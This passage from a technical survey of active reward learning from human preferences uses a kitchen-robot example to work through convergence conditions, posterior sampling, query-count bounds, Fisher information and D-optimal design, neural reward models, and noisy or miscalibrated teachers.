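A learner may also stop because it expects further questions to lose more reward than their answers would gain. Suppose the robot has to choose once between two options that differ by (4, 3). The first is better by 1 under A, and the second is better by 2 under B, so the robot should pick the first only if its belief in A is above 2/3. Before choosing, it can ask (2, 1) as often as it likes, but each question reduces its reward by 0.01.

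If the robot starts with a belief of 0.5, one answer moves it to 0.594 or 0.350. Both are below 2/3, so the answer can't change the decision, and a robot that looks only one question ahead won't ask. A robot that looks two questions ahead will ask, because two answers of "first" would raise its belief to 0.681 and change its choice. The chance to change its choice gains the robot 0.0172 on average. If it stops asking when the first answer is "second", the expected penalty for asking is 0.0162, which is less than the gain.

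The robot must eventually stop querying, however far ahead it plans. Once its belief in B is below 0.005, even learning the truth would reduce its loss by less than 0.01 on average, because the loss avoided is at most 2. The same is true once its belief in A is below 0.01. The robot therefore always stops before it is certain, and sometimes it stops while favoring the wrong reward function.

Economists call this incomplete learning. McLennan (1984), in *Price Dispersion and Incomplete Learning in the Long Run*, showed that a seller who is unsure about demand may never discover it, because the seller may learn nothing more by charging the price that seems best. Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied the general problem in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*. In these models the learner has no separate stage for questions and learns only from the results of its own actions.

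The kitchen robot faces this problem if it has to pick a cleaning method every day. A fast, noisy method differs from a quiet one by (4, 3). The person reacts only to the noisy method, and approves of it with the same probability that they would choose it over the quiet one in a comparison. Suppose A is true, the robot starts with a belief of 0.8 in A, and each day it uses whichever method seems better. In 27% of runs, the person's first reaction is disapproval. The robot's belief in A then falls to 0.55, so it switches to the quiet method and never receives another reaction. Including runs where the robot makes this switch later, it permanently abandons the better method in about 29% of runs.

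Patience reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A robot that values each day's reward at 0.9 times the previous day's will sometimes try the noisy method to learn from it. But once its belief in A is below 1/6, the expected loss from trying is greater than the largest possible future benefit. Three disapprovals at the start take the belief below that level, so even the best possible plan fails in at least 1.9% of runs in which A is true.

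One response is to give the learner a bonus for information gain, as the active-inference rule described earlier does with weight c. Li and colleagues call their condition on c "sufficient curiosity", and a fixed c may not meet it. Suppose (2, 1) is the only informative query, and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.05 only if it asks it. The query is then worthwhile only if c exceeds 1.8 when the belief in A is 0.5, 4.7 when it is 0.9, and 42 when it is 0.99.

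Li and colleagues suggest raising c when the expected information gain is small. This keeps the learner making queries, but it weakens their guarantee because their bound on the number of queries is proportional to the largest c used.

A cooperative teacher can help, but cooperation alone doesn't ensure convergence either. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues model a person and a robot who share a reward that only the person knows, which gives the person a reason to act informatively. For the robot's belief to converge, the person must have opportunities to act in ways that distinguish the true reward from each rival, and must use them often enough for the evidence against each rival to grow without bound. If teaching takes effort, the person may reasonably stop once the robot behaves well enough.

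### Sampling a reward and acting on it

Posterior sampling explores without an explicit bonus for information. The learner draws a reward at random from its posterior and acts as if that reward were true. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) adapts this to comparisons. In each round, the learner draws two rewards and two models of how the environment responds to actions. It computes the best policy for each reward and its paired model, runs both policies, and asks the teacher which result was better.

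As the belief narrows, the two draws agree more often, so the learner increasingly compares a policy with itself. Suppose the robot chooses between options that differ by (4, 3). If it draws A twice or B twice, it compares identical options and learns nothing. The draws differ with probability 0.5 when the belief is even, 0.18 when the belief in A is 0.9, and 0.02 when it is 0.99.

The belief still converges to the truth. If it settled short of certainty, the draws would keep differing at a steady rate, and those comparisons would change it again. But the probability of the wrong candidate typically falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, whereas it would fall exponentially if the robot asked (4, 3) every time. If the decision is between options that differ by (3, 1), the same option is better under both A and B, so the robot acts correctly from the start and never learns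 which candidate is true.

Novoseller and colleagues prove three main results:

- With probability 1 − δ, the sampled rewards converge to the true ones.
- With the same probability, the chance that the learner picks the optimal policy tends to 1.
- With the same probability, the expected total regret after T steps grows at an asymptotic rate of S√(2AT log A), where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. The average loss per step therefore tends to zero.

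These results assume a teacher whose probability of preferring one trajectory to another is 0.5 plus the difference in reward, rather than a logistic function of that difference. They also assume that the learner updates by Bayesian linear regression and draws samples from a posterior that is deliberately widened by an amount set by the parameter δ. In the simulations, the method also worked well with logistic teachers, whom the theorems don't cover.

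The claim about rewards is too strong. All trajectories have the same number of steps, so no comparison can reveal a constant added to every step's reward. In the notation of the regression results, the matrix M = Σ xxᵀ therefore has an eigenvalue that stays at zero. The learner's uncertainty about the average level of the rewards never shrinks, but the proof requires uncertainty to vanish in every direction. At best, the sampled rewards converge to the true rewards up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect the choice of policy when every trajectory has the same length, so the other two results don't depend on the stronger claim.

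A lemma about the environment helps explain why the method explores. If the learner visited some state-action pair only finitely often, it would remain uncertain about the reward there. It would then always have at least a fixed positive probability of drawing a reward high enough to make it return, so it must visit every pair infinitely often.

In *Active RLHF via Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair of draws but aim only at the final policy. Their method, PSPL, starts from an existing set of comparisons, collects more over K rounds, and outputs the policy that is best under the most probable reward. They set aside methods that try to learn as much as possible about the reward because, they argue, developers collect human preferences in fixed batches and can't request them one at a time. Their theorem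 bounds the expected regret of the final policy, and for a fixed initial dataset the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. The theorem does not establish that the posterior over rewards concentrates.

In PSPL's model of the teacher, the learner generally can't recover the true reward weights. The teacher answers according to an estimate of them, drawn once from a normal distribution with variance 1/λ² around the true weights, so unlimited answers would reveal the estimate but not the true weights. With one weight, a prior variance of 1 and λ = 2, the posterior variance can never fall below 0.2. This raises a doubt about the regret bound, which tends to zero as K grows even when λ is fixed. If the teacher's estimate and the true weights favour different policies, more comparisons will lead the learner to the wrong one. Agnihotri and colleagues say the method identifies the best policy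 with high probability as K grows, which is hard to reconcile with a teacher who is confidently mistaken about which policy is best.

### Reserving some queries for random draws

Any of these rules will learn the reward if combined with ε-greedy exploration, which asks a random query with probability ε in each round. The answer model must be correct, and the random queries must come from a pool that can distinguish the true reward from every other candidate. For linear rewards, d linearly independent queries are enough if each has a positive chance of being selected.

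To see why this works, let D be any rival's average KL divergence from the true reward over the random draw. D is positive because at least one query in the pool separates the two.

1. After n rounds the learner has made about εn random draws, and by the law of large numbers their KL divergences add up to about εnD.
2. The remaining queries add zero or more, whatever rule picked them, so the total goes to infinity.
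3. By the martingale argument, the log odds of the true reward against the rival therefore go to infinity with probability one.

The earlier argument about small balls around the true weights extends this result to continuous weights if feature differences are bounded. It holds for every true reward in the prior's support, whereas Kujala's theorem allows exceptions with prior probability zero.

The robot that used volume removal to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) asked (1, 0) forever. If it instead picks one of the two at random in 10% of rounds, it will ask (0, 1) in 5% of rounds and gain an average of 0.0042 nats per round. It will need about 2,000 rounds to get 100 answers to (0, 1), which give expected log odds of 8.3. Random queries also let a decision-directed learner keep learning about parts of the reward that don't affect its current task.

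A learner that acts while it learns will keep losing reward if it makes a fixed share of its choices at random. If the robot uses the noisy method on 10% of days, it will eventually learn whether the person minds, but even then it will use the wrong method on some days. It can avoid this by shrinking the share over time. The proof needs only an infinite expected number of random draws, so a probability of 1/√n in round n is enough. Over 10,000 rounds this gives about 200 random draws, or 2% of the total, and the share tends to zero. A probability of 1/n² is too small, because the learner would make only finitely many random draws.

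The proof also requires each answer to favour the true reward on average or be neutral. This holds when the teacher's answers follow the model. When they don't, a query can count against the true reward on average, and random queries may then provide steady evidence for the wrong reward.

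## How many queries convergence takes

A learner can satisfy every condition for convergence and still need more answers than any teacher would give, like the robot with increasingly similar options that needed over 10²⁸. Speed depends most on how often the teacher errs when two options are almost equally good. If the error rate stays a fixed distance below 50%, well-chosen queries can narrow the belief exponentially fast. In the logistic model, the error rate approaches 50% as the options approach a tie, so the error in the weights shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N after N answers. Choosing queries well then improves only the constant factor.

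### A teacher with a fixed error rate

Suppose the teacher gives the wrong answer with probability p on every query, however close the options are. It is convenient here to measure entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or 0.693 nats. A yes/no answer has an entropy of at most one bit. Of this, the teacher's errors account for

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

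so the learner's expected uncertainty falls by at most 1 − H(p) bits per answer. A million equally likely candidates have an entropy of 19.9 bits. Dividing one by the other gives the smallest average number of answers that could identify the true candidate:

| Error rate p | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 168 |
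| 0.45 | 0.0072 | 2,760 |

No query rule can beat these figures. Tolerating a 5% chance of picking the wrong candidate helps very little, lowering the 38 to 36.

To approach the limit, the learner needs queries that split its belief evenly, with half the probability on candidates that favour each option. Generalized binary search always picks the query closest to an even split. With a fixed error rate, this is the same as maximising information gain, because all answers are equally noisy and queries differ only in how unpredictable their answers are. Volume removal therefore works here as long as no candidate is indifferent between the options, although it can get stuck on useless queries with a logistic teacher.

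There may be no queries that split the candidate reward functions in half. If each available query separates only one candidate from all the others, even an error-free teacher would have to answer about 500,000 queries on average instead of 20.

Even splits also become unavailable near the end, when one candidate has most of the probability, but this adds few queries. Suppose p = 0.1 and some query separates the leading candidate from all the others. Each answer then multiplies or divides that candidate's odds by 9. If the candidate is the true one, moving from even odds to 729 to 1 takes about four answers on average.

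### What happens near a tie

The same method works for a continuous unknown. Suppose the kitchen robot knows that the weight on time saved is 1 but not how much the teacher minds noise. The weights are (1, −c), with c = 1 for candidate A and c = 2 for candidate B. The query (t, 1) has a reward gap of t − c, so it tests whether c is below t. The robot can always split its belief evenly by setting t to the median.

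If the teacher errs 10% of the time at every t, each answer gives 0.531 bits, however much the robot already knows, and typically shrinks the width of its belief by 31%. Kujala restates one of his earlier theorems for cases like this, where the best available gain never diminishes. In the long run, a learner that maximises gain per unit of cost gains information at the best available rate, and no other rule with similarly bounded variances does better. Paninski points out that if the teacher never errs, the procedure is the game of twenty questions.

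A logistic teacher makes the task much harder because its two answers become equally likely as t approaches c, so the queries needed to determine the last digits of c are also the noisiest. The table compares the two teachers when the robot's belief starts uniform over a range of width 1. "Width" here means the width of a uniform distribution with the same entropy as the belief.

| Width to reach | Answers, fixed 10% error rate | Answers, logistic teacher with β = 1 |
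|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 6,830 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 683,000 |
| 0.001 | 19 | 68 million |

Both columns assume the best possible queries. Each additional decimal place of accuracy takes about six more answers from the first teacher, while with the second it multiplies the total number of answers needed by a hundred.

The difficulty remains even if the learner only considers a finite list of candidates. Suppose c is one of a million evenly spaced values between 0 and 3, so that neighbouring values differ by 0.000003. An answer from the logistic teacher then favours the true value over its neighbour by at most about 10⁻¹² nats on average. Reaching expected odds of 20 to 1 between the two takes nearly three trillion answers, compared with 38 in the earlier table for the same number of candidates. With a finite list, convergence is eventually exponential, but its rate depends on how different the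 closest candidates are.

The robot can converge with fewer answers by making its options more different. The query (10t, 10) has a gap of 10(t − c), which has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10 and cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of 100. This works only if the robot can produce such options and the teacher still follows the logistic model when judging them.

### Fisher information

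Fisher information measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. For a logistic teacher it is the matrix

I(x) = β² P(1 − P) x xᵀ

where P is the probability that the teacher prefers the first option under the true weights. If a rival's weights differ from the true ones by a small vector v, the KL divergence per answer is about ½ vᵀI(x)v, so halving the distance to a rival quadruples the number of answers that it takes to rule the rival out.

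The factor P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25, when the teacher is indifferent, and falls to 0.018 when the teacher picks one option 98.2% of the time. The factor x xᵀ grows with the difference between the options. The best queries for fine measurement therefore offer very different options whose advantages cancel out.

Fisher information adds up over queries. In smooth models like the logistic one, if the total grows in proportion to the number of queries N in every direction, the posterior eventually becomes approximately normal, with a covariance matrix equal to the inverse of the total. For random queries from a fixed distribution, Paninski writes the covariance as σ²/N, where σ² is the inverse of the average Fisher information. His main theorem gives the same 1/N rate for queries that maximise information gain, but with the average taken over the best mixture of available queries. In both cases,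 halving the error takes four times as many answers.

Choosing queries improves the constant more when the random queries they replace are more widely scattered. For the robot measuring c, the best query has t = c and Fisher information 0.25. If the robot instead draws t uniformly at random from a range centred on c, it needs 2% more answers when the range has width 1, 31% more at width 4, and 2.5 times as many at width 10. Kujala considers an observer whose threshold for detecting a stimulus could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and calculates that spreading the stimuli evenly over that range takes at least 25 times as many trials as choosing them adaptively. Doubling the range roughly doubles that factor.

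Paninski reaches a similar conclusion by varying the noise instead of the range. The advantage of adaptive queries grows as the zone in which the observer is unsure narrows, roughly in inverse proportion to its width. He also finds that adaptive choice brings no benefit for only one smooth response curve, a section of a sine wave with constant Fisher information. Even then, random queries match adaptive ones only if they all fall on the rising part of the curve.

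Active choice therefore helps most when the learner starts out very uncertain relative to the teacher's noise, because the learner could then have predicted the answers to most random queries. It helps least when the teacher is noisy and the range of plausible rewards is already narrow.

### Several weights and D-optimality

A query that is good for learning one weight may reveal little about another. D-optimality ranks sets of queries by the determinant of their total Fisher information. When the posterior is nearly normal, a larger determinant means that the region containing, for example, 95% of the probability has a smaller volume. The ranking doesn't depend on the weights' units.

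The kitchen example gives a sense of the size of the gain. Suppose any pair of weights is possible, the true weights are those of A, β = 1, and the robot can ask (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (4, 3). All four have a reward gap of 1 or −1 under A, so P(1 − P) is 0.197 for each, and only their directions and lengths matter. The D-optimal plan is to spend half the queries on (0, 1) and half on (4, 3). The table compares it with picking among the four at random:

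| Goal | Answers, D-optimal plan | Answers, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 0.1 for the weight on time saved | 636 | 639 |
| Standard deviation of 0.1 for the weight on noise | 1,017 | 1,221 |
| Standard deviation of 0.1 for the reward gap on (4, 3) | 1,017 | 1,686 |

Random queries need 35% more answers than D-optimal queries to reach the same determinant, however many D-optimal queries are used. By comparison, if A and B were the only candidates, three answers to the query (4, 3) would be enough for expected odds of 20 to 1.

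The D-optimal plan is best for estimating the weights jointly, but not for each weight separately. A robot that needed to learn only the weight on time saved could ask (1, 0) every time and reach the same precision with 20% fewer answers, but it would learn nothing about noise.

The robot can't calculate this plan in advance, because P depends on the true weights. Kujala proves that a learner that maximises information gain finds the plan anyway. For almost every true reward, the average Fisher information of its queries tends to the mixture with the largest determinant, and within some neighbourhood of the truth

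N · Cov → (B*)⁻¹

where Cov is the posterior covariance and B* is that best mixture. No other query rule, however far ahead it plans, can give a smaller determinant in the limit.

The reason is that, once the posterior is nearly normal with covariance Σ, the information gain of a query is approximately

½ β² P(1 − P) xᵀΣx

To first order, the information gain from asking x is proportional to the amount by which asking x raises the logarithm of the determinant. Maximising information gain therefore means choosing the query that increases the determinant fastest. Because the logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the mixture of queries, this process can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. In the kitchen example, once the robot has settled into alternating between (0, 1) and (4, 3), those two queries offer equal gains, while (1, 0) offers 63% as much and (2, 1)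 offers half as much.

Kujala also finds that the remaining uncertainty (entropy) about n weights falls by about (n/2) log N after N answers, so the Nth answer adds about n/(2N) nats of information. For two weights, the hundredth answer adds about 0.01 nats and the ten-thousandth about 0.0001.

This theorem requires more assumptions than the consistency theorem. The true weights must lie in the interior of the allowed region, and the prior density must be positive and continuous there. The ratio of the learner's gain to the largest available gain must also tend to 1 on all but a vanishing share of rounds. A learner that always achieves only half of the largest gain still converges, but it may not achieve the best constant.

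The result also describes the posterior only near the truth. A second peak far from the truth loses probability only about as fast as 1/N, like the neglected alternative in Paninski's example. The variance near the truth falls at the same rate, so the distant peak can account for a lasting share of the total variance. Kujala conjectures that a rule minimising the determinant of the whole covariance would avoid this. The problem doesn't arise for linear rewards with logistic answers and a normal prior, because the log posterior is concave and has a single peak.

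The optimality result extends to queries that take different amounts of time. Kujala considers an observer who takes four times as long to respond when they miss a stimulus. The best stimulus is then one they detect two-thirds of the time, not half, and using it saves 10% of the total time.

### A bound for a finite number of queries

A designer can't tell from asymptotic results how many queries a project needs. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a bound that holds for finite numbers of queries. In their setting, a robot first explores without any reward and collects pairs of situations and actions. It then asks a teacher to label some of these pairs "good" or "bad". A pair's true reward is 1 if the teacher would label it "good" more than half the time, and 0 otherwise.

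The bound depends on two assumptions. One is realizability, meaning that the function f giving the teacher's true probability of saying "good" belongs to a known class F. The other is bounded noise: for every pair z,

|f(z) − ½| > Δ

If the teacher gives the right label at least 80% of the time on every pair, Δ can be as large as 0.3. Ignoring logarithms, the number of labels sufficient to get the reward of every pair in the pool right, with high probability, is proportional to

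dim(F)² / Δ²

Here dim(F) measures the complexity of the class F and is the larger of its Kolmogorov dimension and its eluder dimension. The Kolmogorov dimension reflects how fast the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F grows as the approximation gets finer. The eluder dimension reflects how long a sequence of pairs can be if, for each pair, some two functions in F nearly agree on all earlier pairs but disagree on that one. For linear and logistic models with d features, both dimensions are at most proportional to d.

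The learner chooses its queries using the idea behind the eluder dimension. It scores each pair by the largest disagreement on that pair between any two functions in F that nearly agree on the pairs already chosen, then adds the highest-scoring pair. After N choices, the scores of the chosen pairs sum to at most about dim(F)·√N. Since scores never rise, every pair's score is below Δ once N reaches roughly dim(F)²/Δ². The learner then fits f by least squares, and its estimate is close enough to the truth to be on the correct side of ½ for every pair.

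The scores don't depend on the teacher's answers, so the learner can send all its queries in a single batch. This also removes the complications of adaptive data. The D-optimal plan for logistic comparisons doesn't have this advantage, because its best queries depend on the weights being learned.

The factor 1/Δ² also appears in the counting argument for a fixed error rate, since 1 − H(½ − Δ) is about 2.9Δ² when Δ is small. Going from Δ = 0.3 to Δ = 0.05 multiplies the bound by 36. The square on dim(F) may be too pessimistic, because the number of functions to tell apart grows like the precision raised to the power dim(F), and counting bits then suggests that the number of labels is proportional to dim(F). The theorem also leaves a constant unspecified, so it shows how the number of labels scales but doesn't give an actual number.

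The bound doesn't depend on how good the robot's final policy has to be, but only because noise is assumed to be bounded. A logistic teacher satisfies this assumption with Δ = 0.05 only if every pair has a score below −0.2 or above 0.2. If scores can take any value, some pairs have scores arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive Δ works and precision again improves at the slower rate. The guarantee also covers only good/bad labels, so the learner doesn't find out how good one acceptable action is compared with another.

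Kong and Yang tested the method in a small simulated environment with a linear reward. To find a policy within 0.02 of the best, the active learner needed about 70 labels and a passive one about 200. With a fixed number of labels, the policy's average error was 0.05 for Δ = 0.02, 0.02 for Δ = 0.05 and 0.005 for Δ = 0.1.

### What changes with neural networks

When the reward is a neural network, exact Bayesian updating is out of reach, and learners work with approximations. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares five of them:

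- An ensemble trains several networks from different starting points and treats them as samples from the posterior.
- Dropout trains one network and gets its samples by switching off random subsets of the weights.
- The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained network, based on the curvature of the likelihood there.
- Last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo trains the network normally and samples only the weights of its final layer.
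- PreferenceEKF, the paper's own method, restricts the network to a 200-dimensional subspace of its weights and tracks a normal distribution there with an extended Kalman filter. It updates on each answer once and then discards it.

Several conditions of the convergence theorems fail here. Separation fails for the network's weights because swapping two hidden units leaves the reward unchanged. At best, the belief can concentrate on a set of equivalent networks. The posterior may have many peaks, but the Laplace approximation and PreferenceEKF each represent only one. In last-layer sampling and PreferenceEKF, the learner considers only part of the weight space, and that part may contain no network with the true reward. The informativeness condition may also fail, as it can for any learner with an approximate posterior.

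PreferenceEKF also changes the answer model, treating each answer as a number with a normally distributed error of variance 0.07. A yes/no answer coded as 1 or 0 has variance P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely. On such queries the filter treats the answer as more than three times as precise as it is, so its belief can narrow too quickly. The filter also adds a variance of 0.0001 in every direction before each update to guard against overfitting. This is too small to matter much over 60 queries, but it prevents the belief from shrinking to a point.

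The experiments also use far too few queries for the asymptotic theory to apply. Each comparison changes the filter's uncertainty in only one direction, so after 60 answers at least 140 of the 200 directions are as uncertain as at the start. Good predictions at that stage depend heavily on the prior, including the choice of subspace.

### Active against random querying in experiments

The main experiment in *Subspace Inference* used 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and maze navigation. The reward models were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each learner started with 8 labelled comparisons and then made 60 queries, drawn from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short trajectories. A simulated logistic teacher answered the queries and made mistakes on roughly 5–15% of pairs. Active learners chose the pair with the highest estimated information gain,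 and the others chose at random.

The outcome measure was the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out comparisons. This was summarised over the whole run as a normalised area under the curve, so earlier improvement counts for more. Each method ran with 12 random seeds per task.

| Method | Active minus random | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
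| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Three of the five methods benefited from active querying, although the Laplace result would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for five tests. The paper concludes that PreferenceEKF did about as well with random queries as with active ones. One passage in its appendix claims that every active variant beat its random counterpart, but the results for PreferenceEKF and dropout don't support this.

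The method of approximating the posterior often mattered more than the choice of queries. Active PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble but only 0.01 higher than PreferenceEKF with random queries, which therefore scored about 0.04 higher than the active ensemble. The ensemble gained a lot from active queries partly because it did poorly with random queries.

Two other query rules did worse than information gain. One picks the pair on which the sampled networks disagree most, and the other picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. Neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer sampling did better with either of these rules than with random queries. The second rule has the same fault as volume removal. Choosing queries also takes computing time. Active runs took 12.1 minutes with PreferenceEKF and 780 with last-layer sampling, compared with 9.9 and 572 for random runs.

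Better predictions of the teacher's answers did not lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. In a smaller test with camera images, three tasks and five seeds, the difference between active and random querying varied by task. These networks are all tiny compared with language models, and the paper leaves open whether its approach would work for reward models of that size.

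The experimenters also replaced the simulated teacher with comparisons that crowd workers had made on the same 12 tasks. None of the methods predicted these answers well, and no active variant beat its random counterpart. The paper suggests that the workers' preferences differed, which a model of a single teacher can't represent. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a higher rate of random mistakes could have had a similar effect. With only five seeds, the experiment could also easily have missed a gain as small as the 0.01 that PreferenceEKF showed with the simulated teacher.

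## Teachers who make random or repeated mistakes

Random mistakes slow a learner down but don't stop it from finding the true reward, as long as the mistakes are independent of one another and the learner uses the correct error rate. If it uses the wrong rate, it may still find the true reward, depending on its other assumptions. Mistakes that a teacher repeats are harder to overcome because the learner can't correct them by asking the same question again.

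### Independent mistakes

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) give a very simple convergence proof for a teacher who makes mistakes. The learner has a finite set of items and repeatedly asks a teacher with known β to compare every pair. For each pair, the fraction of answers that favor the first item tends to the true probability P, and the reward gap between the two items is log(P/(1 − P))/β. The proof needs little more than the law of large numbers, but it assumes that the teacher's answer is drawn afresh each time a question is repeated.

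Answers lose their value quickly as they approach guessing. Suppose two candidates rank a pair in opposite orders, and the teacher picks the worse option with probability p. On average, each answer favours the true candidate by

(1 − 2p) · log((1 − p)/p)

nats. Expected odds of 20 to 1 take about 4 answers at p = 0.2, 37 at p = 0.4 and 3,700 at p = 0.49. At p = 0.5 no number of answers is enough. A teacher who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one who is wrong 20% of the time, provided that the learner knows which of the two it is asking.

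If the teacher's error rate is the same on every query, a learner can assume the wrong rate and still converge. A candidate reward's likelihood then depends only on how many of the teacher's answers contradict its ranking, and in the long run the true reward has the fewest contradictions. This holds as long as the assumed and real rates are both below 50%.

The learner's confidence will be wrong, however. Suppose it assumes an error rate of 10% when the real rate is 30%, and stops once one of two candidates reaches a probability of 0.95. It will stop as soon as one candidate is two answers ahead, and will calculate a 1.2% chance that it picked the wrong one, when the real chance is about 16%.

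### Misjudging the rationality parameter

In the logistic model, a wrong β can change the reward that the learner settles on, because the learner infers the size of the reward gap from the teacher's error rate. The mistake changes only the scale of the weights if that scale is free, but it can change their direction if the scale is fixed.

Suppose the kitchen robot considers only A and B, and the teacher has reward A and β = 1, but the robot assumes β = 4. When it asks (2, 1), the teacher picks the second option 27% of the time. With β = 4, the robot expects this 1.8% of the time if the reward is A and 50% of the time if it is B. B fits the answers better, so the log odds of A against B fall by 0.40 nats per answer on average, and the robot becomes certain of the wrong reward. Because it overestimates β, it treats ordinary mistakes as evidence that the two options are nearly tied.

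The same thing happens if the robot considers every direction but forces the weights to have length 1. Suppose the true weights are (0.71, −0.71) and the true β is 1.41, which gives the same answer probabilities as A with β = 1. The robot asks (2, 1) and (4, 3) equally often. The table shows how heavily it ends up weighting noise relative to time saved:

| Assumed β | Learned weight on noise, relative to time saved |
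|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1.41 (correct) | 1 |
| 4 | 1.24 |

With the wrong β, no vector of length 1 matches the teacher's answer probabilities on both queries, so the robot settles on a compromise that depends on how often it asks each one. A robot that assumes β = 4 would reject a method that saves 1.1 units of time but adds 1 unit of noise, although the teacher would prefer it.

Simulations and a user study in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also suggest that overestimating β can badly damage both the learned reward and the resulting behaviour. Fitting β to people's actual answers helped, even when they had systematic biases that the logistic model doesn't describe. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a robot given a correct model of how each simulated person erred did much better than one that always used a logistic model with β = 10. Using the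 wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. Since 10 is a high value, some of that harm may have come from overestimating β rather than from assuming the wrong kind of error.

A wrong β does less damage if the learner uses it only to choose queries. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with simulated teachers whose β values lay between 0 and 2. Performance remained stable when they added random amounts of up to 3 to these values in the step that chooses the next query and teacher. The log-odds argument would suggest this result, because the query rule affects which evidence the learner collects but not how the learner interprets it. The test doesn't show what happens when the update uses the wrong β, and it covers only overestimates.

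To find β itself, the learner needs some reward whose size it already knows, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a calibration reward. This can be money, as in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), where a planner attaches known payments to the options that people compare. Suppose a teacher picks the first of two options 73.1% of the time with no payment, and 95.3% of the time when it comes with a payment of 1. The log odds of choosing it rise from 1 to 3, so β is 2 and the original reward gap was worth 0.5 in money. This assumes that a payment's value to the teacher is proportional to its size.

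### Several teachers with one reward

When several teachers share a reward, the learner can compare their β values without any payments. If one teacher picks the better option of a pair 73.1% of the time and another picks it 88.1%, the log odds are 1 and 2, so the second teacher's β is twice the first's. The common scale of the β values remains unknown.

Freedman and colleagues tested this method on two simulated teachers with β = 0.01 and β = 1. After 1,000 steps of random actions, they rescaled the estimates so that the larger one was 1. They describe the estimates as accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061. But this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is large for a teacher whose true β is 0.01.

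A learner that assumes a single β for teachers who differ has a misspecified model. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof that no single logistic model can represent a mixture of different logistic teachers. The learner can therefore infer the wrong reward even when the scale of the weights is free. Suppose the true reward is B, and half the answers come from a teacher with β = 4 and half from one who guesses. On (1, 0) the pooled answers favour the first option 74.1% of the time, and on (0, 1) they favour the second 75.0% of the time. The guesses keep both figures close to 75%, so a reward gap of 2 looks hardly any larger than a gap of 1.

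A robot that assumes one teacher with β = 1 would infer weights of (1.05, −1.10), which point almost exactly in the direction of A, and would pick the wrong option on (4, 3). These weights reproduce the pooled answer probabilities on both queries perfectly, so more answers to the same two queries would not reveal the problem. The robot could avoid it by recording which teacher gave each answer and using a separate β for each.

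Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and individual β values together. Their algorithm alternates between the two, improving each while holding the other fixed. After each full iteration, it rescales the rewards to a standard size and adjusts the β values to compensate. This fixes the scale without changing any answer probability, unlike the robot that forced its weights to length 1 and kept its assumed β. They prove that the likelihood rises at every iteration and that the algorithm reaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. This result applies to the computation on a given dataset and doesn't by itself guarantee that the estimates approach the true reward as answers accumulate.

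The learner needs to impose only one standard size. Liu and colleagues impose more when they estimate β from data. They let each teacher's β vary by topic but set it to 1 for every teacher on the first topic. In their experiment with language-model data, this treats 14 groups of annotators as equally reliable on that topic, so the model is misspecified if the groups' reliability on it differs.

Some teachers may consistently choose the worse option, which a negative β can describe. The learner then faces an ambiguity of sign as well as scale, because reversing the reward and every β leaves all the answer probabilities unchanged. Suppose each of five teachers has an 80% prior chance of being reliable and a 20% chance of being contrary, independently of the others. After unlimited answers, the learner knows that three teachers agree and two take the opposite view. The odds that the three are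 the reliable ones are

(0.8³ × 0.2²) / (0.2³ × 0.8²) = 4 to 1

and further answers from the same teachers can't improve them. If four teachers agreed and one differed, the odds would be 64 to 1.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali et al., 2026) resolves the ambiguity by assuming that reliable teachers outnumber contrary ones. Its learner begins by giving every teacher's answers equal weight, so the majority determines the reward's direction. It then learns to ignore teachers who guess and reverse the answers of contrary ones. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, it found the correct direction about 99% of the time. The teachers don't have to answer the same queries, but their comparisons must overlap enough to connect their β values through the shared reward.

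### Choosing which teacher to ask

If the learner knows each teacher's β, it can choose whom to ask. In the restaurant simulation described earlier, Barnett and colleagues found that choosing among 21 teachers by expected squared error or expected log loss worked better than the simpler rules. The learner had to find three weights, each on a grid from −10 to 10, and started from a uniform prior.

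Every method received the same random pairs of restaurants, so only the choice of teacher differed. Each of the two rules did best on the measure it minimised.

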